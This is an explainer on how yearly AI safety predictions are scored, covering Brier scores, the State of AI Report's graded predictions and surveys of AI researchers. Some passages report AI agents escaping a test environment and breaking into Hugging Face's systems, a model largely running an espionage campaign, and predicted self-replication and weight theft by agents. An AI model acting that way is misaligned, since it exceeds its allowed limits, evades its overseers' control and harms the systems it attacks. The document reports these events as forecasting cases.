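# How Well Yearly Predictions and Verdicts on AI Safety Have Held Up

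## What counts as a prediction about AI safety, and how it is scored

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their makers did not intend. The term also commonly covers laws and company rules with the same aim. Since about 2016, many people have published statements, often yearly, about where the field is heading. Investors and researchers write annual reports that end with lists of predictions, and academics survey AI researchers. Forecasting organisations run tournaments that compare domain experts, who specialise in the subject of a question, with superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, announce what they expect and what they plan to do, and commentators post their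 own forecasts.

Nobody checks most year-ahead commentary on AI, according to State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, but officials and companies still act on forecasts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) examined methods for predicting artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. They found that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes, which are needed to measure forecasters' accuracy. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the machine-learning researcher Carlini (2024) favours keeping records because many people he talks to hold very confident opinions about AI, and would have been just as confident and completely wrong five years earlier. Checking old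 predictions can also help correct newer ones. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the AI Futures Project, compares the first year of the group's well-known 2025 scenario with events and uses the slower real pace to work out later dates for the rest.

### Predictions, verdicts, promises and warnings

A prediction is a statement about a future event that someone can check by a given date. A verdict is a judgement on the present state of AI safety and has no such date. The same document often contains both. In January 2026 the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra published ten predictions about tasks AI would manage by the end of the year, and in August she scored them in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). In the same post she writes that "we are profoundly unprepared" for a sudden acceleration in AI. This is a verdict, so later evidence can support or undercut it,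 but nobody can score it as a hit or a miss.

Promises resemble forecasts but need a different test. If a lab says it will publish a safety assessment with every new model, it largely controls whether that happens. A broken promise is therefore evidence about the lab's conduct or priorities, but only weak evidence about its foresight.

Warnings are harder to score because they usually carry an unstated condition that nobody acts to prevent the harm. If somebody does act and the harm doesn't occur, the warning looks like a failed forecast. Before the year 2000, programmers repaired software that could not handle the new date. Few serious failures followed, and some people later described the effort as an overreaction. Sarma and colleagues list this kind of feedback, in which forecasts affect what they predict, among the limits of current methods. One partial remedy is to state the condition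 openly ("if no government restricts these models, then..."), but the forecast cannot be scored if the condition isn't met.

A warning may also be judged by an event it did not predict. In 2025 the policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote that AI capabilities dangerous enough to cause a very serious incident, with hundreds dead or billions in damage, seemed likely to arrive that year. The yearly collection *2025 in AI predictions* marked this "likely false" because there was no strong sign that it was true. But a dangerous capability can exist for a year without anyone using it, so the absence of a disaster is weak evidence against his prediction.

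### Four kinds of question

Questions about dangerous capabilities concern what AI systems could do if people misused them or no one could control them. One survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025. The median forecast was 30%, and OpenAI did raise it. Many of these questions are about uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI help than without it.

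Safety progress covers the research meant to keep such systems under control, and the resources behind it. In 2022, the State of AI Report predicted that more than $100 million would go within a year to organisations dedicated to alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A grader can easily check a prediction about funding, but it is much harder to write a checkable prediction about whether the research made any system safer.

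Incidents and harms are events in which an AI system caused damage or nearly did. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a standing group that answers new questions about such events and other topics every few months. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

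Governance questions concern what governments and institutions will do. The same panel put even odds on the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union restricting the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, though a newspaper reader might well have counted it.

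Predictions about the outcomes that worry people most, such as human extinction, can hardly be scored. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a domain where feedback on accuracy is slow and proxies for long-run results are hard to find. Yearly questions are at best such proxies. A good record on them is some reason to trust a forecaster about the next year, but a weaker reason to trust the same forecaster about 2100.

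### How the scoring works

The simplest measure is the hit rate. A grader marks each prediction a hit, a partial (it met some of the stated conditions) or a miss. There are then two ways to count:

strict hit rate = hits ÷ predictions graded

hit rate with half credit = (hits + ½ × partials) ÷ predictions graded

A forecaster's score can depend a good deal on whether partly correct predictions get credit. State of AI Report made ten predictions in 2025 and later graded two as hits, five as partials and three as misses. That comes to 20% if only hits count and 45% if partials get half credit. Neither figure accounts for how difficult the predictions were or how sure the forecaster was about each.

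Probabilities help with the second problem. Carlini recommends attaching one to every prediction, so that a forecaster who turns out wrong can tell a confident error from a guess. The usual way to score them is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an automated forecasting system, gives the standard form:

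Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event i, oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and n is the number of questions. Someone who says 70% gets (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up both outcomes, "yes" and "no", and so gives figures twice as large.)

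Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability b but announces p. The expected score is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p², which equals (p − b)² + b(1 − b). The first term is zero only when p equals b, so exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse. The second term comes from chance. It remains even if the forecaster knows the true probability, and it is much larger for a coin toss (0.25) than for an event with a 5% chance (0.0475).

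Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequencies of events. To check it, a grader takes all the events to which a forecaster gave about 70% and sees whether about seven in ten happened. Cotra gave about 80% to five of her tasks and about 20% to the other five, so good calibration would mean roughly four successes among the easier tasks and one among the harder. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

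A score also needs a point of comparison, and the usual minimum standard is the no-change baseline, the forecast that things will stay as they are. This means answering "no" to questions about whether a new event will happen and repeating the latest figure for questions about a quantity. Graders often express the comparison as a skill score, 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score), which is positive when the forecaster beats the baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* explains that individual forecasters in a large 2022 tournament on threats to humanity failed to beat this baseline, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen.

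An invented example shows how this happens. Ana and Ben each estimate the chance that each of twenty AI disasters will happen next year, such as an automated attack that blacks out a city or a poisoning planned with a chatbot's help. Ana gives all twenty a 0% chance. After studying the list, Ben gives four of them a 50% chance each and the rest 0%. By the end of the year, one disaster has happened, and it is among Ben's four.

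| Forecaster | Forecasts | Sum of squared gaps | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0% on all twenty | 1 × 1 + 19 × 0 = 1 | 0.05 |
| Ben | 50% on four, 0% on sixteen | 4 × 0.25 + 16 × 0 = 1 | 0.05 |

Both score 0.05, and Ana can claim that 95% of her answers were right. In a year without any disaster, she would have scored a perfect 0 and Ben 0.05 again. But Ben's forecasts would have been more useful to an official, who could have prepared for four disasters, one of which happened. Ana's gave no reason to prepare for any. State of AI Report defends its own riskier predictions on the same grounds, arguing that a forecast that nothing unusual will happen scores well but is uninformative. A logarithmic score, the main alternative to Brier's, would have given Ana an infinite penalty for putting 0% on something that happened.

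Averaging Brier scores over a mixed list of questions also distorts the results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of 50 toss-ups and 50 rare events with a 5% chance each. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the toss-ups scores about 0.125. One who has no insight into the rare events but lowers the toss-up score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.10, which looks clearly better. For AI safety, where the rare events are often the ones that matter, that ranking is backwards. Because the average depends on the mix of questions, Brier scores from different sets of questions are also not comparable.

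### Where grading goes wrong

Predictions are often hard to score because of how they are worded. Carlini observes that people will say that AI can never reason, which nobody can refute, but avoid testable claims such as that AI will never beat a human at Go. In 2018, State of AI Report predicted that deep learning would "continue to dominate the discussion"; a year later it graded the prediction a partial and said it was not clear how to evaluate the claim. Careful forecasters have this problem too. Cotra gave a 20% chance that AI would write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. By August 2026, AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her that the systems could not explain the work well enough to write the paper. She judged the prediction "beaten in spirit", which is reasonable, but she was scoring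 her own forecast.

A clearly worded forecast can still be misread. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its members what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three descriptions as the best match for AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the average answer for the fastest description, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. A critic objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate who is expected to win 55% of the vote, for example, may have a far higher chance of winning the election. The institute changed its text. The critic also cited an earlier survey in which the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X". A co-author of the panel report replied that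 this reflects the difficulty of eliciting very small probabilities more than the phrasing of questions in general. In either case, a grader who takes such a figure at face value is partly scoring the format of the answer.

A question can also become impossible to score if the measure it depends on is dropped. The survey with a question about OpenAI's weapons rating had a parallel one about persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category from its framework before the end of the year, so the question was never answered.

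Forecasters who grade their own predictions have a stake in the result. State of AI Report counted its alignment-funding prediction as a hit because Anthropic had raised up to $4 billion. Anthropic does alignment research, but it is also a frontier lab that spends heavily on building more capable models, and a stricter grader could have asked how much of the money went to a "dedicated" alignment organisation. Publishing the reason for each grade at least lets outsiders make that objection. Outside graders also have to make judgement calls. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), which grades a 2024 essay on the future of AI, interprets ambiguous claims as a careful reader would have at the time, and acknowledges that this rule affected its only "Wrong" grade.

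Scores also depend on which predictions are graded. Most of the predictions about 2025 in *2025 in AI predictions* overestimated what AI would do, likely because, as the compiler notes, people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be those who expect a lot. Cotra's list may lean the other way. She picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI, so their early arrival may overstate progress on messier work. Early scoring also leaves out long-term predictions. When the 2022 tournament was first scored, only 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes, all of them short-term.

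Questions whose answers share a cause give less evidence about a forecaster than the same number of independent questions. Epoch AI notes that scores on the tests in its survey tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying level of capability. A forecaster who guessed that level correctly would look right on all five questions. The standard correction divides the number of questions, n, by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is the correlation between the forecaster's errors. With an assumed correlation of 0.7, five questions count as about 1.3 independent questions.

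Even when questions are independent, there are usually too few to measure a forecaster's accuracy. Five hits out of ten is compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a true hit rate anywhere from 19% to 81%, and narrowing the margin to ten points either way takes about a hundred questions. The problem is worse for rare events. If twenty disasters each have an independent 5% chance of happening in a given year, there is a 36% chance that none of them happens, and a grader then learns almost nothing about who understood the risks.

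A prediction that comes true after its deadline counts as a miss. In 2018, State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. State of AI Report defends the grade on the ground that, without deadlines, any prediction could stay open indefinitely. Still, a government that had started to prepare in 2018 would have benefited from the three extra years. A grader can record both the miss and the year the event happened.

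## The State of AI Report's graded predictions, 2018 to 2026

The State of AI Report is a free slide deck that covers the past year's AI research, business, politics and safety, and ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Nathan Benaich, founder of the venture capital firm Air Street Capital, has published it every year since 2018. He wrote the first five editions with Ian Hogarth, another investor, who later led the British government's AI Safety Taskforce. Benaich stresses in *State of AI Report* that no AI vendor or lab sponsors the work, but his firm invests in AI companies. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a review of the 2025 edition, notes that he acknowledges conflicts of interest without specifying them.

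The grading rules are public. Each prediction should name an event, a threshold and a deadline, and the next edition publishes the grade with a one-line reason. State of AI Report defines a partial as a prediction that got the direction right but failed a specific condition, for example because the event was smaller than predicted or a different company was responsible for it. Benaich (2025), in *State of AI Report 2025*, adds that when a prediction joins two developments, the grader should test both. Of the 69 predictions graded by October 2026, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses.

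| Edition | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict hit rate | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
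| Total | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

Each edition makes so few predictions that most of the variation in scores is probably noise. The 2019 predictions did best, but they also had the most time, fifteen months instead of twelve, because that edition came out in June 2019 and the next one in October 2020.

The 2025 set has by far the lowest strict rate, but its predictions were hard. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, a commentary written when they came out, reports an estimate from the AI model GPT-5-Pro that about 3.1 of the ten would come true, and two did. The set's five partials are more unusual. Only 8 of the previous 59 grades were partials, and if all 13 were scattered at random over the 69 predictions, a given set of ten would contain five or more about one time in sixty.

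Benaich's rules also forbid editing a prediction after publication or quietly revising a grade. The scorecard notes one exception, a 2023 prediction that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running trained models. The 2024 edition broadened the wording to "acquires or builds" and graded the prediction a hit, partly because large cloud companies were building their own chips.

Two other grades may have changed later. The commentary lists the 2024 predictions about the EU's AI Act and a foreign state's investment in an American lab as "No", but the scorecard now lists both as partials. The commentary may have simplified the original grades, and Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* gave only the total, 5 out of 10. Counting the two as partials raises that year's half-credit score from 50% to 60% but doesn't change the strict rate. Some outsiders think Benaich grades himself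 too harshly. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in the commentary, said the 2024 set could have earned 7 or 8 out of 10.

### The eleven safety and policy predictions

The State of AI Report's scorecard page, *AI predictions for 2027*, tags every prediction by topic. Of the graded predictions, four are tagged "safety" and seven "policy". A recount confirms five hits, four partial hits and two misses among these 11. Their success rate is 45% (5/11) counting only full hits, or 64% (7/11) with half credit for partial hits. The other 58 predictions score 48% and 56% on the same measures, so on these figures safety and policy were about as predictable as the other topics.

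Eleven cases can't establish much more than that. The exact 95% confidence interval for the strict rate runs from 17% to 77%, so the record is consistent with a forecaster who is right about one time in six or one who is right about three times in four. The rates also depend on which tags are included. Adding the seven predictions tagged "geopolitics" lowers the strict rate to 39% and the half-credit rate to 56%.

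The last column below shows how a strict outside grader might apply the published rules.

| Edition | Prediction, shortened | Published grade | Strict regrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A major institution withholds key research for geopolitical reasons | Hit | Partial |
| 2019 | A major AI company substantially changes its governance | Miss | Miss |
| 2022 | Dedicated alignment organisations receive over $100 million | Hit | Partial |
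| 2022 | An elected politician backs regulating labs like biosafety labs | Miss | Miss |
| 2023 | A generative media company faces investigation over the 2024 US election | Partial | Miss |
| 2023 | US or UK regulators investigate the Microsoft–OpenAI deal | Hit | Hit |
| 2023 | Global AI governance makes limited progress | Hit | Hit |
| 2024 | Labs change data collection as court cases reach trial | Hit | Partial |
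| 2024 | The EU softens early implementation of its AI Act | Partial | Partial |
| 2025 | An AI-driven attack triggers a NATO or UN emergency debate | Partial | Miss |
| 2025 | The Supreme Court strikes down a Trump order banning state AI laws | Partial | Miss |

The regrades give two hits, four partials and five misses, or 18% strictly and 36% with half credit. Several of them are debatable.

The earliest prediction, from 2018, was that a major research institution would "go dark" and stop publishing key work "due to geopolitical concerns". The report counted this as correct, citing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit that made its research "non-disclosed by default", and OpenAI, which at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2. But neither gave rivalry between states, the predicted cause, as its main reason. The institute feared that its results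 could help others build dangerous AI sooner, and OpenAI cited misuse such as fake news and spam.

**2019: company governance.** Benaich and Hogarth predicted that at least one major AI company would make "a substantial change to their governance model". A year later they graded this a miss, writing "Nope, business as usual." That seems right. OpenAI had created its capped-profit company in March 2019, but that was three months before the prediction.

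**2022: alignment funding.** This hit is doubtful because Anthropic is both a safety researcher and a frontier lab. State of AI Report now cites two different funding rounds as evidence for it. The scorecard cites the September 2023 round of up to $4 billion, while *The Calls We Got Right* cites the $450 million that Anthropic raised in May 2023 and said would support further safety research. The May round is better evidence because it had a stated safety purpose and the $4 billion was only a maximum. But *The Calls We Got Right* also says that AI safety had become "part of the frontier-lab capital stack", which comes close to conceding the doubt about Anthropic's two roles.

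The 2021 edition had also predicted that Anthropic would establish itself as "a third pole of AGI research" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), which describes a rival to OpenAI and DeepMind more than a dedicated alignment organisation. Justifying the hit without Anthropic would require adding up the money that went to dedicated groups, and neither page does so. For scale, the 2025 edition put the yearly spending of eleven major American safety organisations at $133 million. A large sum that went to a different kind of recipient fits the published definition of a partial.

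**2022: biosafety rules.** The 2022 edition also predicted that an elected politician in the UK, the US or the EU would back a proposal to regulate AGI labs like biosafety labs, which must take stricter precautions as they handle more dangerous germs. Calls for regulation grew, but the State of AI Report found no politician who backed this approach and graded the prediction a miss. In September 2023, Anthropic adopted safety levels for its own models, loosely based on the biosafety system. A lenient grader might have counted that, although the prediction was about elected politicians.

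In 2023, Benaich predicted that a generative AI media company would be investigated over misuse in the 2024 US election campaign. In October 2024 he graded this a partial, explaining, "Not yet, but there's still time." The election was less than four weeks away, so he could reasonably have left the question open. But the rules give partial credit for meeting some of a prediction's conditions, and having time left isn't one of them. In the same edition, he gave nearly the same explanation ("Not quite yet") for a prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion to train a single model, but graded that one a miss. The scorecard still shows the election prediction as a partial, with the original explanation.

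The 2023 prediction about the Microsoft–OpenAI deal was clearly correct, although it concerned competition more than safety. Britain's competition authority began examining in December 2023 whether the partnership amounted to a merger, and the US Federal Trade Commission ordered companies to provide information about this and similar deals. A strict grader could object that neither step was a full formal investigation.

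**2023: global governance.** The prediction was "limited progress on global AI governance beyond high-level voluntary commitments". Benaich counted it as a hit because the international summits at Bletchley and Seoul had produced only declarations and voluntary commitments. Most outsiders would agree. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024, but it was not yet in force.

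However, this hit deserves little credit. The prediction sets no threshold for "limited", and it is close to the no-change baseline, since binding global agreements rarely take less than a year. Excluding it leaves ten of the eleven predictions, with four hits.

**2024: training data.** The State of AI Report predicted that frontier labs would make "meaningful changes to data collection practices after cases begin reaching trial". The evidence for grading this a hit is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and OpenAI's paid partnerships with publishers and other content owners. The commentary from 2025 accepted the grade, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A settlement pays for past conduct, and Anthropic reached this one before its trial began. Paid licences weren't new either, since the scorecard counts OpenAI's six-year deal with the image library Shutterstock towards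 a prediction from 2022.

**2024: the EU's AI Act.** The prediction was that early implementation would be "softer than anticipated after lawmakers worry they've overreached". Benaich graded it a partial because the European Commission was phasing in obligations and relying first on a voluntary code for general-purpose models. The Act already contained staggered dates and provided for such a code, so neither is clear evidence of a retreat. Still, according to the commentary, one "could definitely make a case" for the prediction, and a partial is a fair compromise.

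In 2025, Benaich predicted that a cyberattack using deepfakes (faked video or audio) or AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) would trigger "the first NATO/UN emergency debate on AI security". The word "emergency" matters because the UN Security Council had already discussed AI. Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes South Korea's plan for an open debate on 24 September 2025, about two weeks before Benaich published the prediction.

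Half of the prediction then came true. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. On 23 September, the UN Security Council heard from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls this the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

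But France, which held the presidency that month, convened the meeting two months after the attack. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes it as a briefing during the annual General Assembly. Benaich had explained before grading what he would accept. State of AI Report's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* requires an urgent session in response to a specific attack and rules out a scheduled debate. It also lists incidents that lead to briefings but no emergency session among the "nearest misses". By that test the prediction missed. The argument for a partial grade is that the attacks helped put AI safety before the Council, and an official who had prepared for such a meeting would have found the work useful. The commentary had given the prediction a 12% chance and said it would take "really a lot" to come true.

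**2025: state AI laws.** The last of the eleven predictions was that President Trump would issue an order banning state AI legislation and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. (The commentary quotes a version that doesn't mention the Court, but *Summary of Current AI Status in 2025 and Predictions for 2026* (2025), from the same month, mentions a Supreme Court ruling, so the shorter version is probably a paraphrase.) In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order couldn't cancel any of those laws by itself, so it wasn't quite a ban.

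Benaich had published a test for this prediction too. State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* defines a partial as lower-court rulings against the order and a miss as litigation that does not reach the Supreme Court in time. He later graded the prediction a partial, citing only the order itself and the absence of a Supreme Court decision, not any lower-court ruling. That grade is defensible under the general rules, since the administration did act against state laws, but the prediction is a miss under the specific test.

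### Why the predictions missed

Benaich thinks his misses have more to do with timing than direction. He also describes cases where he correctly predicted a trend but not who would drive it. In the State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Apple*, he explains that AI running on personal devices did gain ground, but because of smaller open models and rival assistants rather than the Apple research he had bet on.

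The two published misses on safety and policy fit this account quite well. OpenAI's boardroom upheaval came in late 2023, more than three years too late for the 2019 prediction about governance. Air Street Press suggests that disputes over safety may have been central to the upheaval. In the biosafety case, the idea spread through a company instead of a politician.

However, two cases are weak support, and it is a little too easy to excuse a prediction for its timing. Some major AI company was almost bound to eventually change how it governed itself, so a late success shows little foresight. Naming the wrong actor can also be a serious error in a safety prediction, because a company can drop its own safety levels, unlike a law, when they become inconvenient. Anyone who relied on the biosafety prediction would have expected a kind of protection that didn't exist.

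Neither explanation covers the predictions that one event would cause another. An AI attack and a Security Council meeting both happened in 2026, but the attack did not trigger an emergency session. Trump's order came within two months of the prediction, but no Supreme Court ruling followed. Institutions are slow and may respond in a form that nobody specified. Four of the five partials from 2025 joined two events in this way: these two, a prediction that a film made with AI would win praise and cause a backlash, and a prediction that opposition to data centres would sweep the country and sway elections. The fifth, on scientific discovery by AI agents, fell short mainly because people disagreed about how important the discoveries were.

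Half credit raises the scores of these joint predictions. Suppose that the first event has an 80% chance and that, if it happens, the second has a 20% chance. Both will happen only 16% of the time, but with half a point for the first event alone, the expected score is 0.16 + ½ × 0.64 = 0.48. A forecaster can therefore look about as accurate as a coin toss even when the bold part of each prediction usually fails. Benaich may not have intended this, but it makes the 45% for 2025 hard to interpret. With so many joint predictions, the record would be clearer if he graded each part separately.

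Benaich also graded the data-centre prediction too early. It concerned elections in November 2026, but he graded it in October, just as he had graded the 2023 election prediction before the vote. The early grading is part of the reason both predictions received a "partial".

In a July 2026 analysis, before he graded the 2025 set, Benaich also concluded that he was better at predicting technology and its builders than dealmakers and governments. His figures don't clearly support this for policy. He scored 67% there with half credit, against 63% for research, but the policy figure came from only six predictions, including the one about limited global progress.

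### The open safety predictions for 2027

The 2026 edition contains nine new predictions, and Benaich gives no probabilities for them. The full text of one is "AGI 2027". In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean critique of the list, Lee (2026) considers this prediction impossible to grade because the report doesn't define AGI. The three predictions with the safety tag are more specific.

The most serious prediction is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal "the complete weights of a closed frontier model" from a leading lab. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with them and enough computing power can run the model without the lab's safeguards. Lee rates this prediction as moderately hard to grade, since outsiders may never learn of a theft. The thief has good reason to keep quiet, and the lab may not notice the theft or may not want to disclose it, so a miss in October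 2027 would only mean that no theft had become public. The prediction also doesn't specify how much of the attack an AI must carry out for it to count as "AI-led". In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, its model carried out 80 to 90% of the operation, a share that a grader would probably accept.

Benaich also predicts that a deployed agent will copy itself outside its environment and keep operating after its original instance is shut down. The July attack on Hugging Face would not have counted, regardless of what the agents copied, because they were in an internal evaluation and had not been deployed. The prediction doesn't specify whether the agent must act against its operators' wishes, so it could come true if a criminal told an agent to spread to other computers. That would still be a serious incident, but it would be evidence of misuse rather than loss of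 control.

The third prediction is that US labs will officially launch frontier cyberdefence products to help others counter threats from frontier AI. Benaich (2026) argues in *State of AI Report 2026* that the Hugging Face attack showed the need for them. When the company asked commercial AI models to help investigate, their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained the attackers' commands, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead. A launch is easy to verify, and the labs have commercial reasons to go ahead, so this is probably the most likely of the three predictions to be marked correct. It is also the least informative about safety, because a product launch would count as a correct prediction even if the product stopped no attacks.

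## Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI draws on hundreds or thousands of researchers who have published at leading AI venues, whereas the State of AI Report depends mostly on one investor's judgement. The research project AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The questions stayed nearly the same between rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the answers also show how researchers' expectations have changed.

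AI Impacts' survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". At first it invited authors from two machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it expanded to six venues and wrote to about 20,000 people, 15% of whom took part, according to the *FAQ* on its methods.

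### How the answers become dates

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain how they turned the 2023 survey answers into forecasts. For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the respondents were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to become that likely. The other half were given periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the probability that the milestone would be reached within each.

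The researchers then fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve often used for waiting times, to each person's three points, and average the curves:

F(t) = (1/N) × Σ Fᵢ(t)

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability respondent i gives of the milestone being reached within t years, and N is the number of respondents. The published date is the year in which F reaches 50%. It can differ a good deal from the typical respondent's date. If three people put the chance of reaching a milestone by 2040 at 90%, 40% and 20%, the average is 50% and the published date is 2040, although two of the three think it will probably take longer.

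A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it usually can't pass through three points. It also always climbs towards 100%, which misrepresents anyone who thinks a milestone may never be reached. Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls.

Respondents forecast when each individual task would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. This definition makes early arrivals easier to grade than late ones, because a public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one may only mean that no lab has tried.

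### Milestones that have come due

The 2016 survey covered 32 tasks. The table compares six of the forecasts in its published paper with events.

| Task | Even odds by | What happened | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | People still won that year's contest against machines | Late |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | The program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 | On time |
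| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Robots could fold mixed laundry by 2024, but slowly | Late |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Language models could do this for major languages by about 2023 | On time |
| Write a high-school essay that would get a good grade | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by early 2023 | About three years early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek far exceeded the top human score on a past paper in 2025 | About 25 years early |

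In March 2023 the researcher Patrick Levermore scored the 2016 forecasts for these narrow tasks. He judged that the respondents had expected nine milestones by then and that ten had happened. Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, only a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to every question. He also found that making every forecast 1.5 times sooner or later would have worsened the score, so the timing was about right overall.

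The largest errors came to light later, in mathematics. In 2023, Grace's respondents expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that the December 2024 round produced a median date of about 2054 for the same kind of problem, which was, if anything, slightly later than the 2023 forecast.

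In September 2026, less than two years after that survey, OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. AI Impacts published the 2024 results also in September, so this forecast was already wrong, or about to be, when readers first saw it.

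Half of all events should come before a well-calibrated median date, so one early arrival does not prove that a forecast was bad, but this one came very early. If the respondents had thought a solution equally likely in every year, a median of 2054 would imply only about a 3% chance of one by September 2026. Forecasters in tournaments also badly underestimated progress in mathematics, so the error was not limited to AI researchers or to the survey's method.

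The 2023 respondents did better on commercial and software tasks, which they expected AI to achieve much sooner. Grace and colleagues highlight three milestones that respondents gave at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028: building a payment-processing website from scratch, downloading a language model and fine-tuning it (training it further) without help, and writing a song that listeners can't tell from a new one by a popular musician.

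The first two have very probably arrived early. By April 2026, according to figures in Todd, AI systems could complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours, with an 80% success rate. A payment site is a bigger job, but the question was about what a leading lab could achieve with up to a year's effort, not what a product does reliably. AI agents also now fine-tune open models as part of ordinary research. The song is probably feasible too, but it is harder to grade. Many listeners can't distinguish AI-generated music from human music in general, but an imitation of a particular artist has to fool people who know that artist's work, which is harder.

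Researchers have generally underestimated AI progress, but physical work may be an exception. Laundry folding came later than predicted. The 2023 respondents expected AI to be able to wire a new home in 17 years, and nothing has yet contradicted that forecast.

### The moving date for human-level machines

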